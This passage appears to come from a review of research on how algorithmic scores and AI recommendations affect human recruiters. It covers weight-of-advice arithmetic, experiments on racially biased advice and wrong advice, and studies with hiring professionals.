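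Across the studies that used this task, the model's predictions correlated at 0.53 with the students' results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' predictions. Yet people who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This held even for most of those who had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes had no comparable effect on their willingness to bet on their own predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

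Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, a preference for algorithmic advice that they call algorithm appreciation. They asked 202 participants to estimate a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants and almost exactly right. They told some people that the advice came from other participants and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm. The average weight of advice was 0.30 with the human label and 0.45 with the algorithmic one. Other researchers who were asked to predict the outcome of a similar experiment expected aversion.

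The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Participants in the weight-guessing experiment had never seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups in the earlier experiments, who had not seen the model perform either, also preferred it or were indifferent. The experiments also measured different outcomes. The 2015 experiments offered an all-or-nothing choice, so a person who refused to stake all her pay on the model would be counted as averse, even though she might still have moved her own estimate some way towards the model's.

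People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgment they compare it with. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. A recruiter who has read the CV is in the latter position, because she has her own opinion to weigh against the score.

The crucial difference between recruiters and the participants who turned against the model is feedback on errors. The participants saw the correct answer after each case. Recruiters get no such feedback on people they reject, and wait months for feedback on people they hire. Logg and colleagues mention employee selection as a case in which choosing one option prevents anyone from seeing how the other would have turned out. This missing and delayed feedback favours appreciation over aversion. But a recruiter can spot some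 errors at once, such as a written summary that misreports the CV in front of her, and a few of those might be enough to make her discount the tool's scores.

Professional experience could reduce algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting tasks to 70 US national security professionals and 301 people recruited online. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the lay participants', which shows that giving advice little weight can reduce accuracy. National security forecasting differs from recruitment in many ways, so this is at most a reason to doubt that results from online participants apply to recruiters.

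### Influence and error

A recruiter who shifts her judgment towards an algorithm's score may make a better or a worse decision. Researchers can tell which only if they know how accurate she and the software each are on their own.

Suppose that both estimate how well an applicant would do the job on a scale of 0 to 100. Suppose too that their errors are unbiased, so that neither is too high or too low on average, and independent, so that the size of one error gives no clue to the other. Let σₕ be the spread (standard deviation) of the human's errors and σₛ the spread of the score's. If the recruiter gives the score a weight *w* and her own estimate the remaining 1 − *w*, the variance of the error in the combined estimate is

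(1 − *w*)²σₕ² + *w*²σₛ²

and this is smallest when

*w* = σₕ² / (σₕ² + σₛ²)

If the recruiter's errors have a spread of 10 points and the score's errors have a spread of 20, the best weight to put on the score is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2. The combined estimate then has an error spread of about 8.9 points, slightly better than the recruiter's alone, so even a score half as precise as she is is worth some weight. At a weight of 0.4 the spread is back to 10, and at 0.5 it is 11.2, worse than if she had never seen the score.

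If the spreads are reversed, the best weight is 0.8. A recruiter who moved only 30% of the way towards the score would then have an error spread of about 14 points, compared with 8.9 at the best weight. In the first case, the same weight of 0.3 would have done almost no harm, giving a spread of 9.2. Weight of advice alone therefore cannot show that a recruiter relies too much on a score.

When the two spreads are equal, the best weight is 0.5. This is also the usual benchmark for advice from one randomly chosen person, but Logg and colleagues note that people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice. In their weight-guessing experiment, the advice was far more accurate than a typical individual guess, so even the people who gave it a weight of 0.45 followed it too little.

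Independence is the least realistic assumption for hiring. A recruiter and a model that read the same CV may both overrate a famous employer, and both will miss whatever the CV leaves out. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight becomes

*w* = (σₕ² − ρσₕσₛ) / (σₕ² + σₛ² − 2ρσₕσₛ)

With spreads of 10 and 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 100 − 100 = 0, so the score should get no weight. A recruiter could easily give it some anyway, because an algorithm whose errors resemble hers will often produce scores close to her own estimates, and she may take that agreement as confirmation.

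If a biased score consistently rates people with employment gaps 10 points too low, a recruiter who gives it a weight of 0.2 will rate them 2 points too low, and some who would otherwise have been just above her pass mark will lose an interview. Giving the score its ideal weight reduces random error but still passes on part of any bias and part of the variation between identical submissions. At a weight of 0.2, the gap between scores of 5.5 and 7.23 for the same legal officer's CV would become about 0.35 points in the recruiter's rating.

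Researchers call it "appropriate reliance" when people follow advice that helps and reject advice that does not, but they have not agreed on how to measure it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent studies, found three competing conceptions of reliance and clear gaps in the measures used. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's performance with the best possible combination of the human's information and the AI's, much as the formula above does. This comparison requires a prediction the person made before any contact with the AI, and a correct answer to score it against. Experimenters can obtain both by choosing a suitable task, but employers usually have neither. A study of working recruiters may therefore be able to show that scores influence them, but not whether that influence is appropriate.

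### What a sound test would compare

In their 2026 review of recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei propose that a useful experiment should compare at least four arrangements, with recruiters working under:

1. no AI
2. an AI prediction without a rationale
3. an AI prediction with a rationale linked to evidence in the application
4. a selective system that defers to the recruiter or asks for more information

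Comparing the first two arms gives the average effect of showing a score. Comparing the second with the third shows the effect of adding a rationale, which could help recruiters catch errors or merely make the score more persuasive. Zhao and Wei warn that an interface can make unsupported reasons look authoritative. The fourth arm tests whether recruiters do better when the software gives no score for applicants it cannot assess.

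None of the four varies the score for the same applicant, so the design would not measure algorithmic sensitivity. A researcher could measure it by randomly showing recruiters in the second arm a higher or lower score for the same applicant, which is easy with fictional applicants but ethically difficult with real ones. To measure filtering, the researcher would also need to give recruiters a ranked list too long to finish.

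Zhao and Wei want such studies to record decision time, how often recruiters correct the system and how serious the remaining errors are. They also want them to measure differential reliance, which is whether reviewers defer to the system more for some groups of applicants, kinds of job or levels of confidence. For example, a recruiter might override low scores for graduates of universities she knows and accept them for everyone else, and an average over all applicants would not show this difference.

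Such a test requires many decisions. In the hypothetical vacancy, the recruiter's selection rate among the algorithm's favourites rose from 70% to 85%. By the usual statistical conventions, a researcher would need about 120 such applicants in each arm to detect that rise, and about 1,250 in each arm to detect a rise from 70% to 75%. Decisions by the same recruiter also tend to be similar, which raises the number needed. A study of differential reliance needs at least that many applicants from each group.

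## Experiments with online participants and students

Researchers usually use fictional applicants and volunteers who are not recruiters, so that they can show the same applicant with different scores to enough people to detect a difference. These experiments can establish cause and effect more clearly than an employer's records can. It is much less certain whether the effect would be the same size for working recruiters, and that depends a good deal on the task the volunteers did.

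### Racially biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had usable data from 528. Each participant did four rounds of screening. In each round they read a short job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview.

Two of the five applicants were White and qualified. Another two were qualified and were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's assigned group. The fifth applicant's CV described a career in a different occupation. Names and entries such as a post in an Asian student union signalled the applicants' race. Of the 16 occupations, eight were high-status jobs paying $110,000 to $135,000, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and eight were low-status jobs paying $30,000 to $35,000,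 such as housekeeper and usher.

The first round came without advice. In the other three, a green tick or a red cross beside each applicant showed whether an AI model supposedly recommended an interview. No model was running, and the researchers had scripted the advice at three levels of bias:

- neutral advice recommended one White applicant and one from the other group
- severely biased advice recommended both qualified applicants of one race and neither of the other
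- moderately biased advice favoured one race most of the time

Wilson and colleagues set the moderate level realistically by having three language models rank the same kind of CVs against the job descriptions. The models favoured White applicants, and the moderate advice did so to the same degree. For high-status jobs, this advice favoured White applicants about 74% of the time. Other participants saw advice that favoured non-White applicants just as strongly.

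The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more White than non-White applicants.

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.493 | 0.414 |
| Neutral | 0.488 | 0.537 |
| Moderately pro-White | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Severely pro-White | 0.904 | 0.848 |
| Moderately pro-non-White | 0.250 | 0.227 |
| Severely pro-non-White | 0.093 | 0.138 |

Participants showed no clear racial preference without advice, but biased advice shifted their choices toward whichever group it favored, for both kinds of job. Thirteen of the 16 comparisons between biased advice and either neutral advice or no advice were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

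Wilson and colleagues also argue that participants followed the moderate advice very closely, since 75% of participants favoured White applicants when about 74% of the advice did. That is a little too strong, because their test only failed to find a difference between the two rates, and the rates could match even if many participants went against the advice they saw.

### What the 90% means

The probability of 0.904 became the study's headline figure. It is easy to misread as the share of recommendations that people followed.

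The researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked the unqualified applicant. In every remaining round, the participant had chosen three of the four qualified applicants, either both White applicants and one non-White applicant or one White applicant and both non-White applicants. The outcome is which of these combinations the participant chose, so a probability of 0.904 means that the qualified applicant left out was non-White about nine times in ten.

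This can be converted into each applicant's chance of an interview. If *p* is the probability of a White majority, then

White applicant's chance = (1 + *p*) / 2

non-White applicant's chance = 1 − *p* / 2

With no advice, the White and non-White applicants each had about a 75% chance of being selected for a high-status job. Under severely pro-White advice, the White applicant's chance rose to 95% and the non-White applicant's fell to 55%. The non-White applicant's chance was then 58% of the White applicant's. US agencies commonly treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of adverse impact, a gap in selection rates large enough to draw scrutiny under employment law.

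The same arithmetic gives a rough value for algorithmic sensitivity, which is how much decisions about the same person change when the advice is more favourable. A White applicant for a high-status job had a 95% chance of being picked under severely pro-White advice and a 55% chance under the reverse, a difference of about 41 percentage points before rounding. The task allowed a difference of at most 50 points, because a participant who picked both recommended applicants still had to pick one of the other two.

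Participants had to pick three people, but the severely biased advice put a tick beside only two, so everyone had to choose at least one person the software had advised against.

Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, describes Wilson and colleagues' experiment fairly accurately in the body of the article, but the headline is wrong about both the people and the percentage. The participants were members of the public, 39% of whom reported a small amount of experience in hiring or managing employees. Norton also reports a conclusion that biased advice changed what reviewers thought a qualified candidate looked like. The experiment recorded whom participants chose but did not ask them to rate the applicants' qualifications, and someone can choose the recommended person without thinking that person is better.

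### Advice between equals

The four qualified applicants were meant to be equally good, so that any racial difference in the choices would come from the applicants' race or from the advice. Participants could therefore follow the advice without choosing a worse applicant.

On her own, a participant might rate all four applicants at 70 out of 100, but she has to leave one out. If she gives the recommendations a weight of only 0.05, the two applicants with ticks move slightly ahead and she picks both. A participant who gives the recommendations a weight of 0.9 makes the same choice. The experiment cannot distinguish these two participants, although only the first would ignore the software as soon as she saw a real difference between applicants.

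The applicants were not perfectly matched. ChatGPT wrote eight work histories for each occupation, and 40 other Prolific users rated how well qualified each one seemed, with about five ratings per history. Wilson and colleagues kept the four with the most similar ratings. By their measure, the remaining differences were large for home health aides but small for 12 of the 16 occupations, so most participants would have compared applicants who seemed about equally qualified.

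The software also never recommended the fifth applicant, whose CV was for another job. Recommending him would have tested for automation bias, because his CV would have contradicted the recommendation. The results therefore show that recommendations can determine which of several similar applicants people choose, but not that people would prefer a weaker applicant to a stronger one because software recommended the weaker one.

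This should not reassure employers much. A recruiter with hundreds of applications will often have to choose among candidates who seem about equally good, and if a biased score decides each of those choices, one group will lose interviews even if she gives the score very little weight. She could also defend each decision individually, since everyone she picked was qualified.

### The order of the rounds and the missing data

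Wilson and colleagues always put the round without advice first, so that advice from an earlier round would not affect choices made without it. Any difference between the first round and a later one could therefore partly reflect practice or tiredness. They randomized the order of the other three rounds and whether each participant saw advice in line with racial stereotypes or against them. The contrast between 0.904 and 0.093 does not depend on the first round, and it is the strongest evidence in the experiment.

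The researchers excluded about a third of the data from the final analysis. The 575 participants completed 2,300 rounds. The researchers first removed the rounds in which someone chose the unqualified applicant, which left 1,955. They then discovered that the first wave of participants had seen the wrong proportions of neutral and moderately biased recommendations, and excluding those rounds left 1,526.

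The first exclusion is the bigger statistical problem. The unqualified applicant had a red cross beside his name in every round with advice, but was unmarked in the first round, which had none. Some careless participants may therefore have picked him without advice and avoided him with it, so the remaining rounds with and without advice may come from slightly different mixes of people. This could shift the estimates somewhat, but it seems very unlikely to have produced a gap of 81 percentage points between opposite kinds of advice. The second exclusion mainly makes the neutral and moderate estimates less precise.

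The participants also had less reason than a recruiter to resist the advice. They were pretending to hire, received $8.65 whatever they chose, and would never meet the people they picked. They read in the instructions that the researchers wanted to know whether AI tools could make hiring more efficient, so they may have thought they were supposed to use the advice.

### People who thought the advice was poor

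After the screening, participants rated the quality of the recommendations as good, fair or poor, and said how important the recommendations had been to their decisions. Those who rated them poor still tended to follow them. When severely biased recommendations favoured non-White applicants for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants than people who saw no recommendations. Wilson and colleagues appear to mean percentage points, which would mean these participants responded to the recommendations at least as much as the average participant did.

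People who said the recommendations had not been important were more selective about which advice they followed. Severely biased advice that matched common stereotypes, with White applicants for the high-status jobs and non-White applicants for the low-status ones, changed their choices by only 4% on average. Equally biased advice that contradicted the stereotypes changed their choices by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was more obvious, so people already inclined to discount the advice noticed it and resisted.

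These results give some reason to doubt a recruiter who says she ignores the score. However, the analysis was exploratory, and participants answered single questions about three sets of advice (neutral, moderate and severe) together. A participant might have called the advice poor because of one set but followed another. The applicants were also tied, and a person can think a recommendation is poor but still use it when she has nothing else to go on.

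### Noticing a biased score and correcting it

Picking three people from five leaves little room for partial disagreement. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) let participants change the scores. The 260 German-speaking participants, most with no hiring experience, saw eight applicants for a management job and eight for a software job. Each profile had a photograph, a short career summary and a percentage score on a slider.

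Some applicants came in pairs with nearly the same qualifications, one with a German name and one with a Turkish name. About half of the participants saw almost identical scores for the two applicants. The others saw a biased version, in which the Turkish applicant scored ten points lower. The software's final shortlist in that version also never included a Turkish applicant, whatever changes the participant had made.

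When the researchers asked directly, about 60% of the participants who had used the biased software had not noticed the bias. The biased-software group nevertheless changed the scores more than the group that saw fair scores, by an average of 11.8 points per applicant compared with 9.5. In the management round, the biased-software group raised the first Turkish applicant's score by 4.7 points, compared with 0.8 in the fair-score group. The two groups' corrections for the second Turkish applicant did not differ significantly.

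The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the bias remained. If the first four applicants formed the two German–Turkish pairs in the order the researchers list them, participants removed about two to seven points of the ten-point penalty on Turkish applicants, depending on the pair and the job. That left between a third and four fifths of the penalty in place.

Several features of this task may have helped them. Fair scores would have been easy to work out, since applicants differed mainly in the seniority of their past posts and whether they had worked in IT. The instructions invited participants to test the software and adjust its scores, while many recruiters can only accept a score or disregard it. The photographs may also have made the bias easier to spot.

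Wilson and colleagues cite four earlier studies with inconsistent results on whether people pass on a model's bias or reduce it. The four include this one and a 2022 study by Peng and colleagues, *Investigations of performance and bias in human-AI teamwork in hiring*. Some inconsistency is to be expected, because participants edited a number in one experiment and had to leave out a candidate in another.

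### Right and wrong advice

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people could check the advice against a correct answer. The 1,403 participants, in Germany, decided whether applicants were suitable to head quality management at a car company. They compared 16 two-page CVs, one at a time, with a list of criteria, and exactly half of the applicants met all of them.

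A control group worked without advice. The other participants received a verdict on each CV from an earlier screening, and about 75% of these verdicts were correct. The researchers chose at random which CVs came with a wrong verdict, so differences in participants' accuracy between correct and wrong advice are not due to some CVs being harder to judge.

Four of the experiments used students. The second experiment used 242 human resources employees, just over half of whom worked in selection or recruiting, with an average of three years' experience in the field. The table gives the percentage of CVs that participants judged correctly.

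| Participants and conditions | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 45 seconds per CV | 68.2 | 72.7 | 57.6 |
| HR employees, 45 seconds per CV | 68.2 | 71.4 | 55.9 |
| Students, 60 seconds per CV, some with heatmaps | 70.6 | 78.4 | 61.1 |
| Students, no time limit, some with heatmaps | 72.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 |
| Students, some with bar charts | 72.0 | 76.9 | 63.0 |

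Wrong advice made people less accurate in every experiment. In the first, students who received a wrong verdict agreed with it 42.4% of the time, while the control group misjudged 31.8% of the CVs without help. Wrong advice therefore added about 11 percentage points of error, which is a quarter of the agreement that Cecil and colleagues describe as overreliance. Among the HR employees, it added about 12 points.

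In both of these experiments, the advice changed judgements of the same CV by roughly 15 percentage points out of a possible 100. This figure is the difference in accuracy between correct and wrong advice. It is also the algorithmic sensitivity, because the two kinds of advice are opposite verdicts on one applicant. Wilson and colleagues' participants came much closer to the maximum in their task, which was 50 points. The experiments differ in many other ways, but a likely reason is that Cecil and colleagues' participants could find out from the CV whether the advice was wrong.

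Advice of this quality helped participants little overall. It was correct 75% of the time, but wrong advice lowered accuracy more than correct advice raised it. For students in the first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by 4.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 10.6, so the two effects cancel out when about 70% of the advice is correct. For HR employees the break-even point is about 79%, higher than the accuracy of the advice they received. These estimates assume that people would respond to correct and wrong advice as they did in the experiments even if the software's overall accuracy changed, which they might not once they had experience of it.

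However, someone who copied every verdict would have scored 75%, better than the average of any group in the five experiments. By that standard, participants relied on the advice too little. In the first experiment, they rejected more than a quarter of the correct verdicts and accepted many of the wrong ones. They could not tell the two apart, and those who followed wrong advice rated its quality about as highly as those who followed correct advice.

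The source of the advice made little difference. In the first two experiments, some participants were told that a new colleague had screened the CVs, and others that AI software had. Students were slightly more accurate with the colleague's advice, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for attitudes to AI and other personal characteristics. HR employees showed no difference. Neither group showed much of the algorithm aversion or algorithm appreciation reported in other experiments.

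The criteria were much stricter than those most recruiters use, because an applicant who missed one was unsuitable however impressive the rest of the CV. Cecil and colleagues needed that rule to score the answers, but it also gave participants a way to reject bad advice, and recruiters often have no such rule. For a post where suitability is a matter of judgement, 15 points could be an underestimate.

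### Explanations and more time

People may follow wrong advice because they cannot see how the software reached it, so Cecil and colleagues tested whether two kinds of explanation would help. The first was a heatmap that shaded words in the CV more darkly the more they had supposedly contributed to the verdict. The second was a set of bars showing how far the applicant met each criterion, green for those fully met and red for the rest. A participant who saw only green bars beside the verdict "unsuitable" could tell that something had gone wrong.

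Neither significantly improved accuracy over the same advice without an explanation, and neither significantly reduced the number of wrong verdicts people accepted. In the third experiment, students with heatmaps scored 74.4%, compared with 70.6% for the control group. But students who received advice without heatmaps scored 73.7%, so little of the gain can have come from the heatmaps.

Some students had complained that 60 seconds was too short, and heatmaps take effort to interpret, so the fourth experiment removed the time limit. Compared with the third experiment, accuracy rose by about two points among people without advice and fell by about one point among those with it. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy by about 11 points, as it had at 45 seconds. Heatmaps may have helped unhurried participants accept more of the correct verdicts, but the effect was not statistically significant in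 this experiment of only 143 people.

Participants who received wrong advice were more confident in their decisions if it came with bar charts, although they were no more accurate. Cecil and colleagues suggest that some participants had spotted the error and felt confident in overruling it. If that were the main reason, their decisions would probably have been more accurate. The charts may equally have reassured people who were about to make a mistake.

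These results also may not apply to the written summaries that tools such as Talenteria now provide, since heatmaps and bar charts are older styles of explanation.

### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested measures that an employer could introduce without changing the software's model. Their 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, used a dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The opening screen showed a rating for each applicant. To check a rating, participants had to click through to the applicant's pages.

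The researchers had planted three errors in each task. The software overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the Austrian and German degree title "Magister". Participants could not detect these errors from the opening screen.

Participants received one of three sets of instructions. A control group read a basic description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The third group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

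The warning about errors increased checking somewhat. In the first task, warned participants opened an average of 15 of the detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds for the control group. Most other measures of checking showed no significant difference. The warning told people to check, so part of the increase may be simple compliance.

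The warning did not lead to significantly better choices. In the first task, warned participants picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants and the control group picked 4.10. In the second task, the control group did slightly better, with 4.46 to the warned group's 4.39. Warned participants nevertheless rated the quality of their decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72 in the control group.

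The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking, choices or self-ratings. Kupfer and colleagues mention that people in an experiment may already expect someone to evaluate them, in which case telling them they are responsible adds little.

The study also compared two displays. Half of the participants saw a single percentage match for each applicant, and the rest saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those who saw the single percentage moved on from the opening screen sooner (after 106 seconds rather than 181 in the first task), but they did not check the applicants' own pages any less and chose about as well as the other group.

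The experiment was small and its tasks were easy, so it could have missed a useful effect. With about 30 people in each instruction group, it had the conventional 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if people made about 0.6 more correct choices out of five. Everyone already averaged more than four, which left barely that much room to improve.

Kupfer and colleagues also measured automation bias only indirectly, inferring it from how little people clicked and read. People who checked more did choose better, with correlations of between 0.28 and 0.49 for the applicants' own pages, but this may be because conscientious people do both. There was no group without ratings, so the experiment cannot show how far the ratings influenced anyone's choices. The results still suggest caution about the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, because an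 employer could cite a warning and a log full of clicks as evidence of compliance without having improved any decisions.

### Seeing the ranking first or last

If recruiters anchor on a score, hiding the ranking until they have read the applications should weaken its influence. Langer, König and Busch (2021) studied this arrangement in an experiment summarised by Kupfer and colleagues. People who received an automated ranking before they could study the applicants were less satisfied with their decisions and less confident in their own ability than people who received it afterwards.

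Those findings concern how people felt about the decision. They suggest that recruiters might accept a delayed ranking, but they do not show that delay makes the ranking less influential. To test that, a researcher would have to vary both the ranking of the same applicants and when people see it, then compare how much the ranking changed people's choices at each time.

### An association test before screening

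Some employers use implicit association tests in training on unconscious bias. Test-takers sort words and pictures into categories as quickly as possible. If they are faster when they press the same key for White faces and words such as "competent" than when Black faces share the key with those words, this counts as an association between being White and having high status.

Wilson and colleagues had some participants take such a test before the screening task and others after it. They report that taking the test first could increase the selection of applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job by 13%. For high-status jobs, the preference for Black applicants rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic applicants by 12.7%. In the comparison with Asian applicants, the change came from low-status jobs, where the preference for them fell by 12.6%.

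The statistical support is weak. The difference between high- and low-status jobs depended on which task came first (*p* = 0.006 for the interaction), but the researchers found no significant differences when they compared particular groups directly. Participants' scores on the association test did not predict their choices, so it is unclear what about the test would have changed those choices. Some participants may have guessed what the screening task was about because they had just sorted faces by race.

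More importantly for hiring tools, the analysis does not show that the test made people resist biased advice. If the test had done so, its effect should have depended on which advice people saw, but that comparison, reported in Wilson and colleagues' appendix, was not significant (*p* = 0.62). Any shift may have applied equally to choices people made without advice. Norton nonetheless presents the 13% as a rise in the selection of candidates "the AI was biased against", and on that basis recommends bias training before each screening session.

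## Experiments with recruiters and other hiring professionals

Only one of the experiments with online participants and students, by Cecil and colleagues, also tested people who work in hiring. Wrong advice lowered the human resources employees' accuracy about as much as the students'. Several other studies recruited only professionals, and their conclusions appear to conflict. In some, recruiters preferred human advice to an algorithm's or largely disregarded the software, while in others they made mistakes by following it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked people to do.

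### Stated trust and actual choices

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) tested 694 members of a French online panel who help select staff at their companies. Just over half had at least three years' experience in selection. Only 5% regularly used software that recommends applicants, and 63% had never used it.

Each participant read a job description for a human resources manager and two short fictitious CVs, one clearly better suited to the job. A control group received no advice. The others received a recommendation from either an algorithm, supposedly developed by a start-up called HR Predict, or the head of a recruitment agency that the company had used before. The researchers randomly assigned the source of the advice and whether it favoured the better or the weaker CV. Participants then rated both CVs out of ten and picked one.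 Those who had received advice also rated their trust in it on a nine-point scale.

| Recommendation | Chose the better CV | Better CV's lead in ratings | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0.54 | – |
| Algorithm, for the better CV | about 68% | 0.63 | 6.6 |
| Algorithm, for the weaker CV | 45% | −0.20 | 6.5 |
| Expert, for the better CV | about 74% | 0.76 | 7.1 |
| Expert, for the weaker CV | 60% | 0.32 | 6.9 |

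The two approximate percentages follow from the published results for each adviser's correct and wrong advice combined.

Participants said they trusted the expert more than the algorithm, even when both gave wrong advice. But 55% of those who received the algorithm's wrong advice chose the weaker CV, compared with 40% of those who received the expert's wrong advice and 36% of the control group. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux call this result paradoxical because the recruiters' choices did not match the trust they reported.

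The paradox is milder than it sounds, because these recruiters trusted the algorithm fairly well, rating it 6.5 out of 9, and trusted the expert slightly more. It is also uncertain whether the algorithm influenced them more than the expert did overall. Participants were about 24 percentage points more likely to choose the better CV when the algorithm recommended it than when it recommended the other one. For the expert, the difference was about 14 points. In the CV ratings, the gap between the two advisers' effects was 0.38 points with a standard error of 0.23, which chance could explain. Still, a recruiter who says she prefers human advice may follow an algorithm at least as readily.

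Wrong advice from the algorithm also lowered the share who chose the better CV by about 20 percentage points, while correct advice raised it by about 4. At those rates, the algorithm would have to be right about 83% of the time before its advice improved choices on balance. For the human resources employees studied by Cecil and colleagues, the figure was about 79%.

Participants who followed the wrong advice did not necessarily do so thoughtlessly. More than a third of the control group chose the weaker CV without any prompting. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that some participants may have assumed the algorithm had noticed something they had missed. The choice had no consequences for an applicant or an employer.

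An exploratory analysis looked at who followed the algorithm's wrong advice. Conscientious people were less likely to follow it. People with more recruitment experience were, if anything, more likely to (*p* = 0.053), and so were people who thought their own assessment was better than the algorithm's. These associations are tentative at best, because the paper gives the number of people in this analysis as 156 in the text and 287 in the table.

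Oberst, De Quintana and colleagues (2020), in *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm*, found that recruiters' choices also showed a preference for human advice. They ran a conjoint study, in which people choose repeatedly between options with varying features, to measure how much each feature mattered. The 135 recruitment professionals made 20 choices about hiring a pharmacologist. They were willing to accept a lower score from a hiring algorithm if a co-worker's recommendation was as strong as possible. The candidate's sex made no difference.

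These participants had to weigh a colleague's opinion against a score, whereas each French participant saw advice from at most one source. A recruiter can always prefer a colleague's opinion to an algorithm's and still follow the algorithm when no colleague has looked at the CV, which is probably the more common situation in early screening. Oberst and colleagues also caution that the choices in their scenario were hypothetical and had no real consequences.

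### Better software and less effort

Recruiters might pay less attention as their software improves. Dell'Acqua models this idea mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tests it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and a wrong one 0. Careful checking always leads to the correct decision but costs her an amount *C*, between 0 and 0.5. She can also skip the check and rely on the software. If *P* is the probability that the applicant is good, given what the software shows, she checks only when

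*C* ≤ *P* ≤ 1 − *C*

Suppose a recruiter minds the effort of checking an application as much as a 20% risk of error. If the software is right 75% of the time, copying its recommendations carries a 25% risk, so she checks every application and gets them all right. If it is right 85% of the time, the risk is only 15%, so she copies its recommendations and gets 15% of them wrong. As the software improves, her accuracy therefore falls at first, then rises back to 100% when the software is perfect.

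To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters through an online platform. He paid their usual hourly rates, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The job posting described a consultancy screening applicants for a large client, so the recruiters had reason to think real interviews depended on their decisions.

Each recruiter decided whether to interview 44 applicants for a software engineering post, judging them only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so the correct decisions were known. Each recruiter was randomly assigned either no software or a tool with one of three levels of accuracy: right almost always, right about 85% of the time, or right about 75% of the time. Recruiters with a tool knew how accurate it was. They all received feedback on 12 practice applications, then assessed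 the remaining 32 without feedback. The main analysis covers those 32 applications for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

| Software | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Almost always right | 84.8% | 18.8 |

The figures for recruiters with software add the estimated effect of each tool to the average for recruiters without any.

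Recruiters with the 75% tool made slightly more correct decisions than those with the 85% tool, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). The evidence for the paper's main claim comes from a second measure, which also depends on how sure recruiters felt. It gives more credit for correct decisions made with confidence and penalises confident mistakes. On that ten-point scale, recruiters with the weaker tool scored about 0.2 points higher (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 with more control variables). Dell'Acqua registered both measures in advance.

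The results on effort also differ somewhat from the title. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as those without software, while the weaker tool made recruiters take ten seconds longer. The number of sections they clicked open, the paper's other measure of effort, barely differed between the groups.

Inattention alone also cannot explain why recruiters with the 85% tool did so poorly. If they had copied every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%, so they must have rejected correct recommendations more often than they caught wrong ones. The model assumes that checking always helps because it reveals the right answer, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification. Recruiters working alone in the experiment were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so overruling a better tool was risky.

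The paper's figures for how often recruiters followed the software are also puzzling. Recruiters whose tool was 75% accurate followed 53% of its recommendations. If following a recommendation means making the same decision as the tool, these recruiters must have rejected about 95% of its mistakes to reach their reported accuracy. That seems implausible for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own.

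Dell'Acqua attributes much of the weaker tool's benefit to experienced recruiters, who were more inclined to use their own judgement. With the 75% tool, they were about 3 percentage points more accurate than similarly experienced recruiters without software, while less experienced recruiters gained almost nothing. With the nearly perfect tool, the experienced group gained 11 points and the less experienced group 17, perhaps because experienced recruiters overruled good advice too often. But only 49 recruiters counted as less experienced, or about 12 in each condition, so these differences are uncertain. They also fit poorly with the French result, in which more experienced recruiters followed wrong advice slightly more often.

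The available manuscript does not name a journal, so it is best treated as a working paper. The registration of the analysis plan was still under embargo when the manuscript was written, so readers could not compare the plan with the results.

### Ratings with and without a score

In the working paper *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) more directly tested the effect of showing a score. Real applicants for a web developer job typed answers to five interview questions, and commercial software used the answers to score each applicant out of 100.

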